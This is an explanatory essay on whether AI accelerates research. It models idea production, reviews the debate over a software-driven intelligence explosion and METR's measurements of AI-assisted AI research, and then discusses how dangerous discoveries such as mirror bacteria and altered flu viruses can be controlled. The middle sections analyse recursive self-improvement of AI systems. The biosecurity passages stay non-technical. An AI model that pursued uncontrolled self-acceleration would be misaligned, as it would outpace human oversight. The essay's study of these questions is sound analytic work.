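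Better prediction can start a search that would not otherwise happen. Suppose a success is worth 100 and a test costs 5. If theory shows only that every candidate has a 3 per cent chance of success, a test returns 3 on average and nobody runs one. If an AI system can pick out candidates with chances of 40, 20 and 10 per cent, and the rest are at 2 per cent or below, those three are worth testing. Testing them in that order until one succeeds takes about two tests on average, and the chance of a success is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 57 per cent.

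Agrawal and colleagues warn that researchers may never get much of this benefit unless testing capacity grows too. Testing several candidates at once saves time but wastes money on tests that an early success would have made unnecessary. Faster tests help most when researchers run them one after another. "Self-driving" laboratories, where robots test what an AI system proposes, are designed to speed up this kind of sequential testing.

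The model assumes a fixed list of parts, which suits molecules better than theories. Adding one new part would double the number of combinations, but the model doesn't cover where new parts come from. Einstein's equivalence principle, for example, was more a reason to add certain parts to the list than a choice from it.

Finding ideas faster shortens a project only modestly by itself. If finding the idea takes 30 per cent of the time and a machine makes it instant, the other 70 per cent remains and the project goes 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. Choosing better ideas can matter more. If better selection raises the success rate from one project in ten to one in five, researchers get twice as many successes from the same number of projects. With instant idea-finding as well, successes arrive 2.86 times as fast. As with AI-generated hypotheses in the laboratory, the gain from selection depends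 on whether the system actually chooses better ideas.

### An equation for the rate of discovery

Economists often describe research with an idea production function, which relates the rate of discovery to research effort and existing knowledge:

dA/dt = θ·L^λ·A^φ

Here *A* is the stock of ideas and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. In AI research, *A* usually means algorithmic efficiency, so it doubles when training to a given standard takes half as much computation. *L* is research effort, and θ is a constant that measures how productive research is overall. The exponent λ describes the effect of having more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and if it is 0.5 they make only 1.41 times as many, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and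 negative if new ones get harder because the easy ones have already been made.

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, θ·L^λ·A^(φ−1). If *L* stays fixed, growth accelerates only when φ is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates of φ for industries from agriculture to semiconductors are well below 1. These industries need more and more research effort to keep growing at the same rate.

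Automation changes this because *L* no longer has to stay fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips might run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose AI labour does grow in proportion to *A*, so that *L* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Then

dA/dt = θ·k^λ·A^(λ+φ)

and the growth rate is θ·k^λ·A^(λ+φ−1). This rises as *A* rises if λ + φ is above 1. With a first doubling of 12 months, three sets of values give:

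| λ | φ | λ + φ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 |

If the pattern in the last row continued, *A* would double infinitely many times in about 64 months. Some physical limit would stop this first, but the equation can't be used to predict how soon.

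Whether discovery depends on recombination or rare insight affects several terms of this equation. If each searcher has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, going from 100 searchers to 1,000 raises the chance that somebody solves it from 63 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Ten times the effort gives 1.6 times the result, equivalent to a λ of about 0.2. If each searcher's chance is one in 100,000, the same increase raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent, so λ is almost 1. Rare insight therefore slows progress by lowering θ, but it doesn't lower λ, because extra searchers rarely duplicate one another. This holds only if they search independently, which copies of one AI system may not do.

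With Weitzman's pairs, φ depends on testing capacity. If every pair had a fixed chance of producing a new idea each year, yearly discoveries would grow roughly as A², so φ would be 2 and growth would explode even with a fixed number of researchers. When testing capacity is fixed, as in the example above, discoveries arrive at the same rate however many ideas exist, so φ is 0.

| If AI research turns out like this | Term affected | Effect on speed |
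|---|---|---|
| Accessible discoveries are spread over many problems | λ close to 1 | More AI researchers help almost in proportion |
| Accessible discoveries are concentrated on a few known problems | λ low | Extra effort mostly duplicates other work |
| Important steps need rare insight that AI systems can supply | θ low, λ close to 1 | Progress is slow at first, but scale helps |
| Important steps need rare insight that only people have | *L* stops growing with *A* | The number of able people limits progress |
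| New ideas open up many useful combinations | φ higher | Acceleration is more likely |
| Every combination needs a slow or expensive test | λ and φ lower | Testing capacity limits progress |

### The dispute over a software-driven acceleration

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued, in work for the research organisation Forethought, that AI progress might accelerate sharply without new chips once AI systems could do all the research on AI software. This scenario is known as a software intelligence explosion. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, are among those who have raised doubts about it.

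Much of the argument is about *r*, which Davidson (2026) defines in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency triples each year while inputs grow 2.5-fold, *r* is ln 3/ln 2.5, or 1.2. When growth is steady, the equation above gives *r* = λ/(1 − φ), which, for φ below 1, exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. When *r* is above 1, each round of improvement more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of the next.

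*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns alone probably don't rule out an explosion, though it notes that this finding relies on little data and simplified models. The measurements are also biased because research inputs and training runs grew together in the past. If many algorithms work better at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, some of the measured progress came from bigger training runs, which would stay about the same size in an explosion driven only by software.

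Davidson accepts this but thinks the correction is small, because he guesses that companies compare each model with the previous year's, not a much older one. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. That is a 3.3-fold gain, compared with 2.5-fold when training is held at the 2025 scale. Even this difference could change the conclusion unless *r* is well above the threshold of 1. Growth rates are compared in logarithms, so the smaller gain cuts the numerator of *r* by about a quarter, which would lower an estimate of 1.3 to just below 1.

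The effect of computing limits is harder to determine. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and the number of chips a company has limits how many it can train. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. It can in one version of the paper's model, but in another, which accounts for the growing size of leading AI models, labour and computing power are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

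Which version is right depends on how big experiments have to be. If a company's research chips can run 1,000 tests at a hundredth of full scale, they can run only ten at full scale. Extra AI researchers would have plenty to do if small tests were enough, but most would be waiting for chips if tests had to be full scale. The history of the transformer somewhat supports the pessimistic version, because small experiments would have understated its value. Patel and Han measured improvements in data that did show up in small experiments, but they suspect these improvements matter less in large models.

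Research judgement, which AI researchers often call taste, may also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues note that labour could stay scarce if AI systems can do only some parts of the work. If people must still do a tenth of it at their old speed, the whole can go at most ten times as fast. If AI took over half of that remaining work, the limit would rise to 20 times. The proofs of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether judgement is a bottleneck. Claude found its algorithm for 3-SAT without human input, but an expert guided it to the right setting for the Riemann hypothesis. In both cases somebody had already defined the problem, while a company must also decide which of many research directions should get its chips.

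Cunningham and colleagues combine all this into a rough estimate of whether AI research could keep accelerating itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9 per cent compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity and 15 per cent to a 4-fold gain. The estimate relies heavily on people's judgement of their own productivity, and the researchers think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

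### Measurements from 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he describes most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this stage produces. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3 = 0.77.

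METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the loss of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose at a rate of about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it.

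This does not mean that research became seven times as fast. In a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the break came from a backlog of research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president had described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research arriving at once. If research would have cut the loss by 0.05 a year but none of it reached a model for two years, the first model to use it would show a sudden drop of 0.10, even though the pace of discovery had not changed. Larger training runs, which had become possible in the meantime, could explain why the loss kept falling.

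There are doubts about the measurements too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. It adds that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and stressed that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

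In a separate study, METR looked more directly at whether AI is speeding up AI research. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

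The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check the most important parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

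If the doubling is real and due to AI, research work itself must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result:

1. Progress comes from both better software and more training computation. If the two used to contribute equally and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
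2. Better software needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips grows no faster than before, a given speed-up requires its square in labour, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much in all.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits. But self-reports are unreliable, and the second step assumes that labour can partly replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If labour could not replace experiments at all, no amount of AI labour could have doubled the pace with the same number of experiments. A confirmed doubling would therefore be evidence against the most pessimistic view of computing limits. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence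 (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause for Anthropic's doubling. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Frontier progress roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

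METR partly agrees, since it gives other causes a larger role in late 2025 and credits AI mainly with the current pace. If the main cause is a late switch to a better training method, Anthropic's progress in 2027 should be faster but steady. If the main cause is AI assistance and its effect compounds, progress should keep getting faster that year, unless a shortage of chips for experiments holds it back.

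## Whether dangerous discoveries can be controlled

If AI speeds up research, dangerous discoveries will probably come sooner along with useful ones. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that a discovery could eventually destroy civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck rather than careful policy.

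Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. A physicist who noticed this, as Szilard noticed the chain reaction, could not persuade colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, which would spread the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but Szilard could not have known that in 1933.

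Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

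Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias) that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that planning around extreme cases produces bad policy. The lack of such data is evidence against a gradual increase in danger, but much weaker evidence against a single sudden discovery, which would not appear in earlier data.

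### Whether everything possible gets invented

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) made the broader conjecture that unless science and technology effectively stop, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He said this could be false if a possible technology is too hard to develop however long people try, or if people are able to develop it but never do.

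The conjecture sets no date, so it could still be true if a discovery with very few searchers took a thousand years. Bostrom expects neglected capabilities to arrive because general progress makes them easier, until even a tiny effort is enough. If a discovery has a one in a thousand chance of being made each year, and that chance never changes, it takes almost 700 years to reach a 50% chance of having been made. If better tools double the yearly chance every ten years, the wait falls to 56 years, and if they double it every two years, it falls to 16. A lack of searchers is therefore much better protection when tools improve slowly, and AI could improve the tools of many fields at once.

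Many technologies have been delayed for a long time. Charles Babbage designed a calculating machine in the nineteenth century that nobody completed until 1991, although workshops of his time could probably have made the parts accurately enough (Sandberg, *Differential Technology Development*). AI Impacts' *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* describes three technologies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more that people gave up or slowed down: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) gives further examples of strategically promising technologies that many people at the time had thought inevitable.

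These cases refute the idea that people promptly build whatever is valuable, but not the conjecture, which allows for any delay. *Are technologies inevitable* takes a position between the two, arguing that policy can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies but that the major kinds tend to appear eventually.

People who need to prepare for a danger care mostly about its timing. Bostrom agrees, and notes that even a month's difference could be important if a technology creates a risk every month until defences exist. When scientists say that somebody else will make a discovery if they don't, he replies that their work would be a waste of time and money if it made no difference to the date.

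In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the urn is misleading because inventors don't draw blindly. New technologies build on existing ones, so experts could map which lines of research lead towards danger, without checking every possible line, and steer work away from them. But a public map would also help anyone who wanted a dangerous technology. The map would be least reliable for discoveries that overturn what experts believe; in 1937, for example, it would probably have marked splitting uranium as impossible.

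### How much time restraint buys

Suppose ten groups each have a 10 per cent chance of making the same dangerous discovery in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If eight of the groups abstain, it falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, and the average wait rises from about 11 months to nearly five years. Restraint is therefore useful even if some groups don't take part, although the two remaining groups are still more likely than not to succeed within four years.

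Cheap AI changes the result by adding searchers. Suppose it lets 200 small groups try as well, each with a 1 per cent chance per year:

| Groups searching | Chance of discovery within a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ten leading groups | 65% | 11 months |
| Two leading groups | 19% | 4.7 years |
| Ten leading groups and 200 small ones | 95% | 4 months |
| Two leading groups and 200 small ones | 89% | 5 months |

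The eight groups that abstain now gain the world about six weeks instead of almost four years.

This assumes that the small groups search independently. If all 200 use one company's AI system, they may share its blind spots, and the company can stop them all by blocking the relevant requests. A few leading companies can therefore restrain thousands of other searchers who depend on their models. They lose this control once someone releases a comparable model that people can download and run on their own computers, because nobody can recall the copies.

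By holding back, leading companies can therefore gain roughly the time others need to catch up and then make the discovery. If rivals are a year behind and would then need another five months, the gain is 17 months. This might be long enough to fix a software flaw but not to develop and test a new drug. The gain is smaller if a rival is close or a lot of money is at stake, since one company that resumes the work may prompt the others to do the same.

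A company that searches for weaknesses and keeps its findings private can help defenders fix them, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they are doing with encryption. A company that abstains from searching can't warn anyone, but it also has no findings that someone could steal.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

Biologists have tried restraint several times, beginning with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off some of these experiments, because an altered virus or bacterium might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safety rules. The pause had lasted about seven months, though researchers waited longer to do the riskiest experiments. The US National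 Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its official rules in June 1976.

Nobody is known to have broken the pause, but scientists did not always follow the later rules. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used materials the NIH had not yet approved, then destroyed the results and started again.

The historian Luis Campos calls Asilomar "incredibly messy and human" in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), despite its reputation as a model of scientific self-government. He says the scientists started setting rules only after lawyers brought up liability. According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, the molecular biologist James Watson thought his colleagues were delaying research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH later relaxed its rules.

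The conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on the same funders, and nobody had to give it up for good. Scientists who expect to resume within a year or two have less reason to cheat than those who must abandon a subject.

### The bird flu papers

By December 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had already made altered bird flu viruses, in separate projects, that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. That month a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might help someone repeat the work.

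The journals held the papers while experts argued. Supporters of publication said the details would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents feared that someone could use them to start a pandemic. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication, and the board changed its mind at the end of March after reading revised versions. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the request delayed them by four to six months. Bostrom thinks the request may have done more harm than good, because the controversy drew attention to the results.

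Flu researchers were more willing to pause experiments than to censor papers. In January 2012, 39 of them announced a 60-day halt to work of this kind, but it lasted about a year. The US government then stopped funding certain experiments on flu and coronaviruses from 2014 to 2017. Zadeh quotes the security researcher Filippa Lentzos, who noticed that many papers appeared as soon as the NIH lifted this pause and suspected that work had continued in the background. Such work would not necessarily have broken the rules, because the pause applied only to American funding and officials had exempted some projects.

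The two groups had obtained similar results at about the same time. Even if one had kept quiet from the beginning, the other would probably have published.

### Mirror life

The most recent case is the mirror bacterium, which doesn't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life mostly uses only one of them. DNA, for example, coils to the right. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it.

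Ornes reports that chemists at Purdue University mentioned the danger in 1992, soon after another team had made the first mirror-image protein, but hardly anyone took it seriously. At a meeting in February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended that the US National Science Foundation fund work towards mirror bacteria. A team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota received about $4 million. John Glass, who attended the meeting, recalls that nobody there was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease.

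The same year, the foundation Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity risks, including this one. Esvelt took his worries privately to the microbiologist David Relman in February 2022. Relman consulted other experts, hoping one would find a mistake, but none did. In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly called for a halt and released a 299-page technical report. Adamala was among those who had turned against their own earlier project.

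Compliance seems to be complete so far. Think Global Health states that, as far as its authors know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning know of nobody still pursuing it. But both statements rely on people who favour the halt, and neither would account for a secret project. Complying has also required little sacrifice. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimated in November that scientists might be able to create such an organism in 10 to 30 years, so few researchers have given up anything they were about to achieve. That long timeline also makes it too early to tell how much the warning has delayed.

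Institutions have responded to the prospect of mirror life mostly with recommendations. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research that leads to a mirror microbe. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, then regulating the key technologies. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and allow more people to attempt it. As of July, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention was still only an idea, according to BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026).

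The main disagreement is about where to stop. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to produce these proteins more efficiently by building a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell structure that makes proteins. Glass thinks a mirror ribosome would bring mirror bacteria much closer. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the report, told BBC Science Focus that this debate is easier than most because the molecules are useful and not very dangerous, whereas the bacteria would be dangerous and not very useful. He wants a limit well short of creating the bacteria, so that a small breach of the limit would not be a disaster.

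Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. The biochemist David Perrin points out that mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and he expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas thinks they would struggle to find food and compete with natural organisms. Oehm replies that they could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Researchers can safely test parts of the claim that mirror bacteria are dangerous by studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules, but they can't test all of it without making the bacteria.

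### Where control can act

Control can act at several points between an idea and its use:

| Point of control | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the hazard | Funders and well-meaning researchers can avoid it | It tells everyone else where to look |
| Publication | It keeps details from people who couldn't work them out | Others may find them anyway, and defenders know less |
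| Access to AI models | A few companies can stop many users | It fails once people can download comparable models |
| Computing power | Large data centres are expensive and easy to see | The amount of computing needed keeps falling |
| Physical materials | It works even if everyone knows the idea | It can't stop discoveries in software or mathematics |
| Defences built first | They work even if nobody else shows restraint | Some threats may have no good defence |

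According to Sandberg's review of past bans, a ban tends to succeed when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, and the bans have held mainly because demand is so low. Bans on recreational drugs have failed because many people want the drugs and makers can work in small, hidden laboratories. The drug bans did greatly reduce research on the drugs' effects. Researchers need legal funding and a good reputation, so a ban usually affects them more than it affects criminals.

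**Restricting access to AI models** is the newest of these controls. A company can refuse dangerous requests, or offer its strongest models only to users it has checked. Refusals also block some people working on defences, such as vaccine researchers, and they depend on the company recognising that a request is dangerous. Even experts can find that hard. In 1940, two physicists unwittingly published a step towards plutonium. Checking users allows more legitimate work than blocking a whole subject, but it takes time and excludes people whose institutions the company doesn't know.

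Limits on computing power would mainly affect who can train a powerful model first. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept halving every six to eight months, it would fall between 64-fold and 256-fold in four years, and many smaller companies could then reach that level without exceeding the limit. Using a trained model can take far less computation than training it. Claude found its 3-SAT algorithm while producing 14 million tokens, so a rule aimed at huge data centres could easily miss such a discovery.

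Controlling materials is more durable when a technology needs something rare, such as the uranium that nuclear inspectors track. In biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. A similar proposal for mirror DNA would allow short pieces but ban anything close to a whole genome. Screening works only if it covers nearly every supplier, since a customer can go to the least careful one. The United States vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but Bostrom notes that no global system exists and that information is becoming more important relative to samples.

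Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that defences arrive first. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they might have prevented many of the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. Building defences doesn't require every rival to agree, and many defences, such as better monitoring of disease, are useful even if the threat never appears. Some threats are too broad to defend against fully. Vaughn Cooper, one of the scientists behind the mirror life report, told Zadeh that nobody could protect every vulnerable species at once, because the whole planet can't be disinfected.

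Combining several controls can make up for the weakness of each. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) calls for a layered defence against AI-enabled biological weapons, after scientists used AI to produce new viruses. If three controls each stop 80 per cent of attempts, and their failures are independent, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts get past all three. In practice, failures tend to go together, because a person skilled enough to get round one control is more likely to get round the next. The controls also have to be in place before the danger arrives, when it is hardest to persuade anyone to pay for them.

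### Silence, warnings and the costs of secrecy

The case for silence is strongest for ideas that hardly anyone is looking for. Suppose two people would think of a dangerous idea in the next ten years if nobody mentioned it. If a public warning reaches 10,000 people who could act on the idea, and 99.9 per cent of them decide to leave it alone, ten people are now interested instead of two. Even a vague warning can help someone find the idea, because it shows that there is something to find. Clancy's estimates suggest that a typical result could stay undiscovered for decades if its discoverer dropped it, so silence about an obscure idea may gain much more time than silence about a famous problem.

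Mirror life did not fit this description. Scientists were already working towards it for good reasons, with public money, and would have continued if nobody had spoken up. The project also needs years of work and a well-equipped laboratory, so the ten people in the example could not carry it out without a funder. Public warnings make most sense when well-meaning researchers are working towards something dangerous that only a large project could achieve. If one person could act on an idea with few resources, it is safer to approach the few researchers close to it privately. Esvelt and Relman also began in private, and went public only after they had failed to find an error and had briefed several governments.

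Private agreement becomes harder as more people learn the secret. Bostrom and others have described a "unilateralist's curse", in which many well-intentioned groups each decide for themselves whether to publish. Their judgements differ, so the group that most underestimates the danger decides for all. If 20 groups each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a result is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 64 per cent. Groups can avoid much of this problem by agreeing to follow the majority, but they have to know about one another first.

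Keeping quiet about a neglected idea may do less to prevent its discovery once AI can do research. Human researchers leave many subjects alone because they are unfashionable or unlikely to help a career, whereas a company can have an AI system work through hundreds of them at little cost. But in the mathematical successes of 2026, AI systems worked on questions that people had already stated. If AI systems remain poor at choosing what to ask, an idea that nobody has named will still be somewhat less likely to be discovered.

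Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. More people can look for a countermeasure if they know about the threat, and users can't replace a system they don't know is weak. Scientists also can't check a secret claim for errors. Critics could object to the claims in the mirror life report only because it was public. Sandberg reports that American secrecy orders on patent applications reduced further invention and commercial use even after officials lifted them.

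Secrecy also makes officials harder to hold to account. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, despite a legal challenge from the government. The article's author, Howard Morland, argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off limits protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. When a government won't give its reasons for restricting research, the public can't tell a well-founded restriction from a mistaken or self-serving one.

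Bostrom concludes that scientists' attempts to censor themselves have mostly been half-hearted and ineffective, but he adds that the public record may be misleading. If researchers ever agreed to suppress a dangerous idea and nobody rediscovered it, historians would not know to count that success.
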